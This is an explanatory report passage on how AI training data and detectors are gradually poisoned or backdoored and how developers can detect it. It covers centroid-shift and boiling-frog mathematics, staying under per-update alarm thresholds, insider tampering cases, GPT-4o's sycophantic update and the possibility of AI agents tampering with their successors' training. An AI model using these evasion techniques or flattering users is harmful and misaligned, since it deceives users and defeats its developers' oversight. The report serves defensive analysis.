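
*Drift* is gradual change in a model's data or behaviour, whether innocent or deliberate. A spam filter drifts innocently when people start writing about new subjects. An attacker can cause drift through gradual poisoning, by supplying data that shifts the model's general behaviour a little at a time.

A triggered backdoor need not cause visible drift. The payload can change only the answers to prompts that contain the trigger, so if one test prompt in a million contains it, the payload can lower the model's score by at most 0.0001 percentage points. The poison may also affect other answers slightly, but in Hu and colleagues' experiments it barely changed the benchmark scores. Someone who watches average scores would miss such a backdoor even if the model never changed again.

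Updating a model helps an attacker who wants a triggered backdoor mainly because each training run takes in new data, giving the attacker another chance to install one.

| How the model changes | Gradual poisoning | Triggered backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| It retrains on incoming data | An outsider can shift what the model treats as normal | Can enter with any batch of data |
| New versions replace old ones | Small shifts can add up over many versions | Can arrive complete in one version |
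| The released weights stay fixed | Impossible after release | Must already be in the copy that someone downloads |

Frequent updates can also weaken a backdoor when the later training data is clean, as in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who relies on one poisoned version may therefore find that the backdoor rarely works a few versions later. However, poisoned web pages that remain online can also enter the next pretraining run.

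### How to move the centre of normal

The mathematics of gradual poisoning is clearest in a simple detector analysed in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010). The detector turns each request to a computer into a list of measurements, which it treats as a point in space. It averages n past requests to get a centre, c. If a new request lies farther than a distance r from c, the detector raises an alarm. Otherwise it accepts the request and uses it to update c, to keep up with legitimate changes in traffic.

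An attacker wants to send a malicious request that lies far outside this radius. They can send their own traffic but can't edit or delete what the detector has stored. Their best move is to send a harmless request exactly at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious one.

Suppose the detector uses a fixed window, giving each new point x a weight of 1/n and reducing the weight of the old average to make room. The new centre is

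c + (x − c)/n

The poisoned point lies at a distance r from the centre, so the centre moves by r/n. The accepted region moves with it. The next poisoned point can therefore lie slightly farther out, and it moves the centre by another r/n. After i poisoned points, the total shift is

r × i/n

If the detector remembers all its data instead, each new point counts for less than the one before. The first has a weight of 1/(n + 1), the second 1/(n + 2), and so on. The shift is r times the sum of these weights, which is at most

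r × ln(1 + i/n)

To move the centre by D times the radius, the attacker needs nD points if the detector uses a fixed window, but at least n(e^D − 1) if it keeps all past points. The table gives the numbers for n = 1,000.

| Shift of the centre | Points needed, fixed window | Points needed, all data remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 1r | 1,000 | about 1,700 |
| 2r | 2,000 | about 6,400 |
| 5r | 5,000 | about 147,000 |
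| 10r | 10,000 | about 22 million |

After the centre shifts by 5r, the detector accepts a request at six times the permitted distance from the original centre. None of the 5,000 poisoned points raises an alarm, because each is within the radius when it arrives.

A detector that keeps all its past data is far harder to attack, but it also can't keep up with legitimate change. Once it has stored a million requests, it hardly responds to the next thousand, even if all of its users have switched to new software. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed window as a compromise. Doubling the window doubles the number of points the attacker needs but makes the detector about half as quick to adapt.

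They also looked for a better way to choose which old point to discard. Discarding a random point gives the attacker the same progress on average. Discarding the stored point most like the new one should preserve the variety of the older data, but in simulations with 100 stored points and 500 poisoned ones, the centre still moved steadily towards the target. It moved faster when each request had more measurements, and with many measurements this rule was even less secure than the simple average.

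### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

The formulas so far assume that every new request comes from the attacker. Real systems also receive honest requests, which pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov account for this by assuming that a fraction ν of new points are poisoned.

When the centre has moved a distance s, a poisoned point still pushes it outwards by r/n. An honest point lies, on average, at the original centre, so it pulls the current one back by s/n. The two effects balance when νr = (1 − ν)s, which gives

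s = r × ν/(1 − ν)

If 5% of the requests are poisoned, the average shift levels off at about 0.05r, however long the attacker continues. It levels off at 0.25r if 20% are poisoned, and at r if 50% are. To reach 5r, the attacker would have to supply about 83% of the requests.

Gradual poisoning depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, whereas the success of a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Few honest examples contain a backdoor's trigger, but every honest request dilutes an attempt to shift the average. An outsider with a few hundred documents is therefore much more likely to succeed in installing a backdoor than in shifting the general behaviour of a model that learns from millions of people.

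The limit on the shift assumes that the detector keeps accepting all honest requests even after its centre has moved, an assumption Kloft and Laskov themselves call artificial. In practice the detector would start to reject some honest requests, which would then no longer pull the centre back. But each rejection is a false alarm, and the operator can count these. If the system stops learning when false alarms become too frequent, the attacker again makes much less progress. Kloft and Laskov tested their bounds on real web traffic and real attacks, and report that the results confirmed them.

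The analysis also assumes that the attacker knows the exact position of the centre at every step. This is sensible for a security analysis and more realistic than it sounds, because someone who can observe the same traffic can compute nearly the same centre. An attacker who had to guess the position would need more points.

### The boiling frog experiments

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues named attacks that slowly increase the poison "boiling frog" attacks, after the fable of a frog that doesn't notice its water heating up. In their 2008 paper, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, they tested these attacks on traffic measured every five minutes across 54 links of Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites.

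The targeted detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which data vary most. It describes normal traffic by four such directions and raises an alarm when too much of the new traffic doesn't fit them. The attacker controls one site and wants to flood another with traffic without setting off the alarm. Before the flood, they send junk traffic along the same route, varying its volume a lot. When the detector is next trained on what normal traffic looks like, it treats large swings on that route as ordinary.

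On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. In one set of attacks, the attacker added all the extra traffic in the week before the flood. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the affected links doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. These figures are for the more effective of two methods, in which the attacker adds more when the site's traffic is already high. Using more than four directions to describe normal traffic didn't protect the detector.

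The boiling frog version spread the poisoning over several weeks. When traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection. If the increases compound, the links end up carrying about 16% more traffic than at the start, which a network operator could easily mistake for ordinary growth. A 2009 follow-up, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, reports that boiling frog attacks need much less added traffic but a moderately longer period of poisoning.

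Other detectors have resisted poisoning better. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied detectors for industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal measurements and raises an alarm when it reproduces new ones badly. Although it kept training on new data, it resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in one dataset. So retraining on incoming data doesn't always let a patient attacker poison a detector, and the outcome depends on the detector and on what the attacker is trying to hide.

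These systems are all much simpler than a language model, so their numbers can't be assumed to hold for one. But the weakness they share could appear in AI development wherever a check learns what is normal from what it has accepted. Suppose a developer filters web pages with a classifier, then retrains the classifier on the pages it accepted. An attacker who supplied enough pages that barely pass could slowly shift what the classifier accepts.

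### Previous version or fixed reference

A developer who regularly replaces a model can miss gradual tampering by comparing each new version only with the one before. Suppose a test measures how often a model gives biased answers, and the developer investigates if the rate rises by more than 1 percentage point between versions. If an attacker makes each update raise the rate by 0.4 points, no update triggers an investigation, but after three updates the rate has risen by 1.2 points.

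| Update | Change from the previous version | Change from a fixed reference version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 10.0 |

Comparing each version with the previous one never triggers the alarm, even after the rate has risen by 10 points. Comparing each version with a *reference version*, a fixed and trusted copy of the model, triggers it at the third update. But replacing the reference too often lets the change go undetected again. If the developer does so after every second update, the measured change never exceeds 0.8 points.

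Test scores are noisy, which is another reason to compare versions over longer periods. If a model answers about 80% of test questions correctly, and each version answers its own random set of N questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(3,200/N) percentage points. For a change of 0.4 points to be twice the standard error, each version must answer about 80,000 questions. For a change of 1.2 points, about 9,000 are enough. Giving both versions the same questions usually reduces the noise, but the larger change is still easier to detect.

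The direction of the changes can also help reveal tampering. If 25 innocent updates each moved a score up or down by 0.4 points at random, the score would typically end up about 2 points from where it started, because many of the changes would cancel out. If an attacker made 25 changes of the same size, all in one direction, they would add up to 10 points. But many innocent changes also have a consistent direction, since developers spend months trying to push certain scores up.

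The main drawback of a fixed reference is that an improving model will soon differ from its old version on many tests, which will set off the alarm at nearly every update. The developer then has to explain each change, or use the fixed comparison only for things that no update is supposed to alter, such as how the model treats rival politicians. When a reference becomes too old to be useful, it is safest to replace it after people have examined the accumulated change, rather than automatically at each release.

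A fixed reference also doesn't help if the tests leave out the relevant behaviour. In the fictional scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, foreign agents poison a coding model so that it inserts security flaws only in American software. They keep the rate of flaws within the normal range for AI-written code, and the company takes nine months to discover the attack. Banerjee and Aarne add that the attackers could require two triggers at once, so that the backdoor stays inactive during the company's tests. The scenario illustrates how an attacker can hide within the ordinary error rate without changing the model gradually.

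### What official guidance says about telling drift from poisoning

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. The document lists poisoned data as a risk from data collection onwards, and drift as a risk only once a system is in use. From then on, an operator has to deal with both risks at once.

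According to CPO Magazine, the guidance treats a gradual loss of accuracy as a sign of drift and sharp spikes as a sign of deliberate poisoning. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to investigate first, because a sudden fall in accuracy deserves urgent attention, and an attacker who adds a lot of bad data at once will cause one.

A careful attacker can defeat a detector that treats slow change as a sign of innocence. Boiling frog attacks are slow because slow changes look innocent. A triggered backdoor may cause no loss of accuracy, whether it is introduced slowly or quickly. Innocent changes can also be abrupt, as when a hospital buys a new scanner and its diagnostic model starts to receive a different type of image overnight.

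The source of a change would be better evidence of tampering than its speed. If a spam filter has drifted because people write differently now, messages from many unrelated senders should show the same change. If the drift disappears when the developer retrains the filter without one group of accounts' data, those accounts are worth investigating. Retraining a small filter is affordable, but even one extra training run may cost too much for a large language model.

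NSA also advises organisations to verify and validate a system each time new data or user feedback enters the model, and to protect that data as carefully as the original training data. This advice is sound for any kind of poisoning because nobody has to know in advance whether a change is innocent. Its effectiveness depends on what the organisation tests and which earlier version it uses for comparison.

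### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. After the update was released on 25 April 2025, the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The case illustrates how an unwanted change can get through a large developer's checks, although there is no sign of tampering.

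OpenAI had combined several changes in one update, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company says that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the balance towards sycophancy.

This resembles the 0.4-point example, except that the small changes arrived together instead of one after another. Three changes that each add 0.4 points of flattery would pass a 1-point limit separately, but their 1.2-point total would not. To catch this, a developer has to test the combined model as well as its ingredients.

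OpenAI tested the combined model before release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that the offline evaluations missed the problem. The company asked human testers to check tone and style but not sycophancy, though some said that the model seemed slightly "off". It also ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, and released the update because the results were positive.

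The A/B tests compared two versions directly, but they failed because they measured users' approval, and people may well prefer a model that flatters them, at least for a while. To catch a harmful change, a developer needs the earlier version and also has to decide which differences would be bad. OpenAI gave the testers' doubts less weight than the users' approval.

The flattery affected ordinary conversations, so users complained, and OpenAI began to reverse the update within three days. An equally strong political slant would probably have been noticed just as quickly, so the episode does not show that a saboteur could have got every kind of change past the same checks. But a backdoor that affected only a handful of conversations would not have drawn such complaints, and a slight slant spread over many updates might not have either.

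Outsiders can also influence training through the ratings, even though the product's weights don't change between versions. An attacker whose accounts submit many of the ratings could push the next version in a chosen direction. Kloft and Laskov's analysis suggests that the attacker would need a substantial share of the ratings to move the average far, but their result is about a much simpler system. The attacker might get further by concentrating on a subject that few honest users rate.

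The case is also evidence for keeping old versions of a model. OpenAI could give its users an earlier version while it worked out what had gone wrong. If it had overwritten the old weights, it would have had to train the fault out of the new ones without knowing exactly what had caused it.

### How successive versions help a defender

Constant change can make tampering easier to find if the developer saves every version. Several detection methods compare a suspect model with a clean, related one, and a model's previous version is about as closely related as another model can be. For two of Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoors, triggered prompts stood out more clearly when the clean model came from the same family as the suspect. This suggests that a developer with every version can search considerably more precisely than an outsider who has to use a different model for comparison.

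Frequent updates also give the developer a record of how ordinary updates change a model. Khilar's method for finding a trigger in changed weights, for example, needs at least five clean models to establish which changes are normal. Someone who downloads one model may struggle to find five suitable related models, but a company that releases a version every month will have them within half a year.

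Saved versions also help after someone has found a backdoor. Suppose version 64 has a backdoor, version 0 did not, and every version since the backdoor appeared still has it. Investigators can try the trigger on version 32. If the payload appears, the backdoor was introduced in that version or an earlier one, and if not, it was introduced later. Each test halves the range, so six tests identify the first version with the backdoor. For a thousand checkpoints from a single training run, about ten tests are enough. The investigators can then examine the data and code used to produce that version from the one before it.

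The date when a backdoor first appears strong may not be the date when the poison entered. In Hu and colleagues' largest models, the ordinary-string backdoor became much more visible during fine-tuning on clean data. Investigators who looked for the first version with a strong backdoor might therefore have blamed the team that supplied the clean data, even though the poison had entered months before. A backdoor can also weaken in one version and become stronger in another, so a search that repeatedly halves the range of versions may identify the wrong one.

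Checkpoint monitoring is meant to detect tampering during training without knowledge of the trigger. Rachapudi and colleagues describe an existing method called POTS, which takes a checkpoint at regular intervals, fine-tunes it on clean data and measures how the weights drift. A backdoor should make this drift differ from one checkpoint to the next. The method is appealing because it compares the model with itself, so the developer doesn't need a second model that is known to be clean.

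Rachapudi's team argue that POTS treats poisoning early in training as normal behaviour and fails to detect backdoors inserted after the initial training. Their claims call for some caution because they are promoting a rival method. The first criticism is still convincing, because it applies to any monitor that learns what is normal from the model it is meant to check. The second is harder to judge, since such a comparison should be good at revealing a new backdoor in a previously clean model. The answer may depend on whether monitoring continues after the main training run.

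### When the earlier version is already poisoned

Comparing two versions of a model can reveal what changed between them, but not a backdoor that both contain. If poisoned web pages got into the pretraining data, every later version built on that model may inherit the backdoor. Each version will then resemble the last, and a long record of stable comparisons may make the developer more confident in the model.

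The backdoor test that Rachapudi and colleagues propose has the same problem. It relies on their finding that a model which already has one backdoor learns another more easily. The tester writes a few examples of a harmless dummy backdoor and measures the error of the suspect model and of a clean one on them. The test flags the suspect if

L_clean − L_suspect > τ

where L is each model's initial error and τ is a threshold. Suppose the clean model has an error of 6.0, the suspect has 4.5 and the threshold is 1. The difference is 1.5, so the test flags the suspect. Now suppose the developer uses the previous version as the clean model, but it has the backdoor too and also has an error of 4.5. The difference is zero, and the suspect passes.

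A single backdoored model among the reference models can also hide a backdoor. Khilar's method, for example, compares a token's score in the suspect model with its scores in clean models. If a trigger scores −1, 0, 0 and 1 in four clean models and 10 in the suspect, the suspect's score is about 14 standard deviations above the average. But if a fifth reference model is an earlier version that already has the backdoor, and the trigger also scores 10 there, the average rises to 2 and the standard deviation to about 4. The suspect's score is then only about 2 standard deviations above the average, which would be easy to dismiss as chance.

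A developer can reduce this risk by comparing the model with a reference from before the suspected poison could have entered. If the poison may have entered during fine-tuning, the reference is the checkpoint from just before fine-tuning began. If it may have been in the pretraining data, no earlier version of the model exists, and the developer needs a separate model trained on different data. The comparison will then be less precise, because the two models are less closely related. They may also share the backdoor if both learned from the same web pages.

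Single-model scanners don't need a reference, but they have the weaknesses described earlier. The alternative is to check that the reference is clean using signed records of its data and weights instead of its behaviour. However the reference is checked, the comparison is only as trustworthy as the people who choose and store it. An outsider can only hope that the developer picks a poisoned version, but an employee may be able to choose the version or replace the stored copy.

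## What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

An *insider* is anyone with legitimate access to the data, code or weights a developer uses to build a model, including contractors who write training examples as well as employees. Insiders can poison stages of training that outsiders can't reach, and some can change code or weights without poisoning any data. Knowing which checks the developer runs helps an attacker much less than being able to get around them, and insiders leave records that outsiders don't. The common claim that insiders are especially hard to catch because they know the checks is therefore only partly right.

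### Access, authority and knowledge

*Access* is what the computer systems let a person do. *Authority* is what the organisation allows the person to do or order others to do. *Knowledge of the security process* is knowing which checks happen, when they happen, and who looks at the results. A person may have a lot of one and little of the others.

Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes how a Beijing engineer surnamed Wang deleted another department's files from servers he was no longer authorized to use. In the summer of 2024, his department told its staff three times to move their data to new servers because it was about to lose the right to use the old ones. Wang confirmed that he had received the notices. About a month later, his old password still worked, and he used it to log in and delete the files.

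An executive who has never logged in to a training cluster may still have the authority to tell an engineer to skip a review. A former employee may know the whole security process but have neither access nor authority. Outsiders can have some of this knowledge too, because researchers publish many of the filters and detectors that a developer might use.

### What each person can change

| Person | What they can change | How precisely | Who might notice |
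|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who publishes web pages | Text that a developer may collect for pretraining | Poorly, without knowing whether the text reaches the model | People who read the page, and the developer's filters |
| Data contractor | Some of the examples used in post-training | Exact wording, but only of their own examples | Reviewers at either company |
| Engineer | Data, training code or stored weights, depending on permissions | Closely, and with a chance to test the result | Colleagues who review changes or investigate faults |
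| Executive | Whatever staff will do on request | Depends on the staff who carry it out | Those staff, who may be reluctant to object |
| Recruited employee | The same things as before recruitment | As closely as the job allows | The employee's colleagues |
| Impersonator with a stolen password | Whatever the account permits | Less closely at first, in unfamiliar systems | The account's owner, and staff who monitor logins |

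In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could practically poison training data. Some large image collections were lists of web addresses from which users had to download the pictures. When a domain name on the list expired, a stranger could buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have been enough to buy control of 0.01% of a collection of 400 million pictures, or about 40,000 of them. They also found that Wikipedia was vulnerable because dataset builders copy it on a predictable schedule. A false edit made just before the copy could end up in the dataset even if volunteers removed it minutes later.

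Those figures describe particular datasets as they were in 2023. Carlini's team warned the maintainers and recommended defences, such as publishing a hash of each picture so that a swapped one would no longer match. Outsiders can still try to poison training data, because developers still collect text that anyone can write. But in such attacks, which Banerjee and Aarne call "spray and pray", an outsider can't control whether a page survives filtering, enters the training run or has the intended effect.

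Most post-training data comes from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne expect that poisoning it usually takes an insider. Users' ratings of answers are a partial exception. A contractor who writes example conversations chooses every word, which suits attacks such as Phantom Transfer that need a large share of a fine-tuning dataset. But the contractor can't see what other suppliers contributed and can't control what training follows.

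An engineer who runs the training can see whether a backdoor has taken hold and try again if it hasn't. Some engineers can also change the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne consider this a lesser threat, because setting weights to zero or adding random noise to them raises the model's error, which shows up in a comparison with earlier checkpoints. That check catches only crude changes and would probably miss changes to a few neurons, as in the Lazarus technique. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about someone replacing the whole model with a poisoned one trained elsewhere.

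In the most extreme case, the attacker is the organisation that builds the model. Das and colleagues studied this case because most earlier research assumed an attacker who slips poison into somebody else's training data and keeps it to 5% or less to avoid notice. A dishonest builder can poison all of the data and arrange it however works best. But control over training doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. In more than 1,000 tests on fine-tuned models, Das and colleagues found it much easier to make a model speak badly of a subject than to make it speak well of one, although Draganov and colleagues did install favourable attitudes by another method.

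A foreign agency could combine several of these positions. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario, the agents trick engineers into revealing their passwords, use them to study the company's data filters, and then place poison in public code repositories in a form the filters will miss. They use their access only to read, so an investigator who reviewed every internal change to the training data would find nothing wrong. The poison came in from the web like the rest of the data.

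### The argument that insiders are harder to catch

The usual argument goes like this:

1. A few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to install a backdoor.
2. Insiders can put those examples where reviewers look less closely.
3. Insiders know what the filters and release tests look for.
4. So an insider's backdoor is harder to detect than an outsider's.

There is good evidence that a few hundred poisoned examples can install a simple payload in a modest-sized model. This helps outsiders at least as much as insiders, since almost anyone can publish 250 pages. Insiders' ability to supply more poison gives them a larger advantage in attacks that need a lot of data, such as Lamerton and Roger's narrow secret loyalty, which took about 60,000 conversations.

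Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet post-training data less rigorously than web data, because companies expect strangers to poison the web and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. This is plausible, but it rests mostly on judgement, since they cite no measurements of how closely companies review either kind of data.

Post-training datasets are also much smaller, which makes them easier to review. Suppose that 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned. The chance that n randomly chosen examples are all clean is (1 − 0.0025)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 1,200. At a minute each, one person could read that many in 20 hours. In the hypothetical web corpus of 250 million documents, which also contained 250 poisoned ones, the same chance of finding one required reading about 3 million documents. The reader must still recognise a poisoned example, but Lamerton and Roger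 found that even an automated rater could do this fairly well when the examples were blatant. Developers who review post-training data lightly therefore do so by choice, and could review it more thoroughly with modest effort.

Timing gives insiders a stronger advantage. Poison from the web enters during pretraining, so the backdoor has to survive all the clean training that follows. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, none of the five models poisoned with 250 documents still produced the payload at the end of training. Someone who can poison the last stage of training avoids most of that loss, even without knowing anything about the filters.

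### What it is worth to know the filter

Suppose a filter removes a fraction d of an attacker's poisoned examples, and the attacker needs k of them to get through. An attacker who ignores the filter has to supply

k / (1 − d)

examples. One who knows the filter well enough to avoid it completely has to supply only k. The knowledge therefore reduces the amount of poison by a factor of 1/(1 − d). The table shows this for k = 250.

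| Share of poison removed | Examples needed without the knowledge | Reduction from knowing the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 25,000 | 100 times |
| 50% | 500 | 2 times |
| 5.8% | 265 | 1.06 times |

Knowing how a filter works helps an attacker more when the filter is better. Against a very good filter, inside knowledge could reduce the number of poisoned web pages needed from a conspicuously large number to a few hundred. Even without it, though, an attacker might be able to plant enough poison. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that removes 99.9% of the poison. Assuming the gibberish result holds for a model that large, they calculate that the attacker would need about 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the data.

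The last row of the table shows the best result from Draganov and colleagues' informed judge against Phantom Transfer. If a filter fails that badly when the defender knows the attack, an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing the filter.

That objection is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had already screened their dataset with the same language model, so they effectively knew the filter. Their result shows that poisoned data prepared with this knowledge can pass, but not how well an attacker without it would have done. But the knowledge wasn't secret, since the filter used a commercial model, and an outsider could test poisoned data against several such models without learning which one a developer uses.

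Knowledge of the release tests matters even less when the tests consist of ordinary prompts, because a backdoor with a rare trigger will pass them whether or not the attacker has seen the questions. Inside knowledge matters more against a specialised detector. An adaptive attacker defeated Khilar's method, for example, but that attacker also controlled how the model was trained. Someone who could only publish web pages would have had trouble using the same knowledge.

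In a large company, one person may also know only part of the security process. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the teams that build different filters apart to limit what each person knows, so they evidently don't assume that companies already do this. They concede that this would slow the work, might make the filters worse, and would concentrate power in the few people who know the whole system.

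Insiders' advantage comes mainly from access to the late stages of training, where they can use less poison and lose less of its effect to later training. If they also know the developer's checks, they can run them privately and revise the backdoor until it passes. Without that access, knowing how the developer filters data helps a lot only when the filter is good and its workings are secret.

### Finding the change and finding the person

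An insider may be easier to identify than an outsider once somebody finds the change, even if the change itself is harder to find. A developer that discovers a poisoned web page may have only a pseudonym to trace. If the company keeps logs that the insider can't edit, they usually show which employee's account changed an internal dataset and when. But if the attacker used a stolen password, the logs point to the wrong person.

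Insiders also risk prosecution and the loss of their careers. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took thousands of pages of confidential material about AI for the benefit of China. Wang, the Beijing engineer, received a sentence of five years and ten months.

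Prosecutors have established ways of dealing with employees who steal documents, as Ding did, or delete files, as Wang did. The law on tampering with a model is less settled. Banerjee and Aarne write that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether that act covers an employee who subverts a model using access the employer granted. The threat of prison also does not deter someone who expects the backdoor to go unnoticed.

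### The ByteDance intern

The most detailed public account of an insider tampering with AI training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The company dismissed an intern, Keyu Tian, in August 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance confirmed the dismissal only in October, after posts about the affair had spread on Chinese social media. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*, ByteDance accused the intern of having "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. The company said the interference had not affected its commercial products or large models, and that some of the online rumours were seriously exaggerated.

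The company then sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, alleging that he had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). According to ITHome's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays a Bloomberg report from October 2026, the court found a breach of contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and took away all his wages from the internship. The outcome of an appeal was not public as of mid-October 2026.

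Tian admits part of this. He told Bloomberg that he had been wrong to shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (Yang, 2026) reports a longer account he gave on a podcast. He said there that he had stopped or frozen the other intern's program by hand about five times in ten days, using code he had asked GPT to write, but he denied that this was poisoning.

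Former colleagues published a much more serious version on the day the podcast came out. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises it and warns that it gives only one side and that Tian had not publicly replied. The colleagues say the interference began in March 2024, in a small project whose model kept producing useless images. The project's leader spent weeks looking for a technical fault. A much larger video project later began to fail every two or three days, and eventually every two or three hours. Engineers in three cities worked in shifts around the clock to find out why.

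For more than two months, Tian's colleagues suspected faulty equipment or ordinary bugs. Huxiu reports that Tian attended the daily meetings about the failures and was in the group chat where engineers discussed what to check next. The colleagues believe he used this information to evade their checks. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an earlier web page of accusations from December 2024, makes the same claim and adds that he altered the weights of models that colleagues had already trained.

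On 30 July 2024, an engineer examined a machine that kept malfunctioning and found that someone had changed its standard software. The login records showed that, apart from the people responsible for the machine, only Tian had logged in during the relevant period. The next day, according to the colleagues, the team found scripts in his storage space that matched the failures.

If the colleagues are right, knowing how the investigation was going helped the insider prolong it, perhaps by weeks. But the login records identified him within a day of the altered software's discovery. The search began only because the training kept failing, so a backdoor that didn't disrupt the training runs or change the scores would have given the engineers no reason to look at that machine.

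The colleagues allege that some of the interference corrupted training data, but they say it was meant to make projects fail. Nobody has claimed that it gave a model a hidden rule.

### Other incidents, and how they came to light

| Case | Who made the change | What changed | Poisoned training data | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Intern | Other people's training runs, to a disputed extent | Alleged by former colleagues | Engineers investigated repeated failures |
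| Beijing company, 2024 | Engineer | 89 terabytes of files deleted | No | Maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours |
| Grok, February 2025 | Employee | Written instructions | No | Users read the instructions |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unnamed person | Written instructions | No | Users saw strange replies |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Outsider | Public code repositories | Yes, by the outsider's own account | The outsider announced it |

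Wang's deletion led to Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, Sing Tao Headline reports. The files included training material that a games department had collected over several years, and the loss stopped its research. Wang said he had thought the data was no longer needed, but prosecutors found messages showing that he had agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power. They concluded that he was clearing space for the acquaintance's model. An appeal court upheld the sentence. Wang had no apparent wish to harm the games department or influence any model, but his access let him do a great deal of damage.

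The two Grok incidents involved the instructions that xAI places before every conversation. In February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its instructions found one to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking for approval, and xAI removed it. In May, Grok began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the instructions, but it did not name the person.

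Neither change altered the model's weights, so xAI could undo each one by editing text. Users could also find the February line because a model can often repeat its instructions, though it can't repeat a rule that training has put in its weights. The public has only xAI's account of who made each change and whether anyone senior knew.

The DeepSeek case is the only one in which someone claims to have given a released model a hidden rule by poisoning its training data, and it has the weakest evidence. Banerjee and Aarne describe it as an established attack, but their source is an article that Pliny the Liberator co-wrote. To confirm the claim, an investigator would need DeepSeek's training data, or a similar model trained without the planted text. The investigator would also have to rule out a prompt injection, in which the model found the text by searching the web while answering.

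These cases came to light because something broke, because users saw the result, or because the person responsible announced it. A quiet backdoor would not be exposed in any of these ways, so the lack of any confirmed insider backdoor is only weak evidence that nobody has planted one. Companies can also keep such incidents to themselves, as ByteDance did for about two months.

### Who is most likely to try

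In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, Banerjee and Aarne rank possible attackers by motive, skill and resources, and consider states the most likely. A state may want to weaken a rival's weapons or infrastructure, and states have sabotaged industrial equipment before, as in the Stuxnet attack on a nuclear programme. States can also pay for long operations. The main restraint on them is the diplomatic damage they would suffer if caught.

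They rate insiders as moderately likely to attempt an attack because harsh penalties deter them, though their access and knowledge make success more feasible. Terrorist groups get the same rating for attempting an attack but a lower one for succeeding, since most could manage only a crude poisoning of public data. Criminals who want money come last because stealing a model's weights or holding a company's files to ransom is simpler and pays better.

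Banerjee and Aarne focus on executives in particular. A chief executive can often override security rules, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the people who would investigate. If one company's models suddenly became far more capable than its rivals', its leaders might be tempted to make those models serve them personally. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also names an AI company executive and a hostile state as actors a secretly loyal model might serve.

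Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and let the cars pollute far more on the road. But many engineers had to cooperate in that deception, and outside researchers exposed it by measuring the cars' emissions in ordinary driving. An executive who can't train a model alone would also have to keep helpers quiet. Junior engineers need fewer helpers, and Banerjee and Aarne note that they also attract less attention.

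Their remaining category is AI agents that have developed goals of their own and tamper with the training of their successors. In early 2026, they judged that models probably could not yet do this but might soon be able to. This part of the ranking will probably go out of date first, because AI companies already use models to write code and intend to automate much of their research. Such an agent would have an insider's access, and the threat of prison would not deter it.

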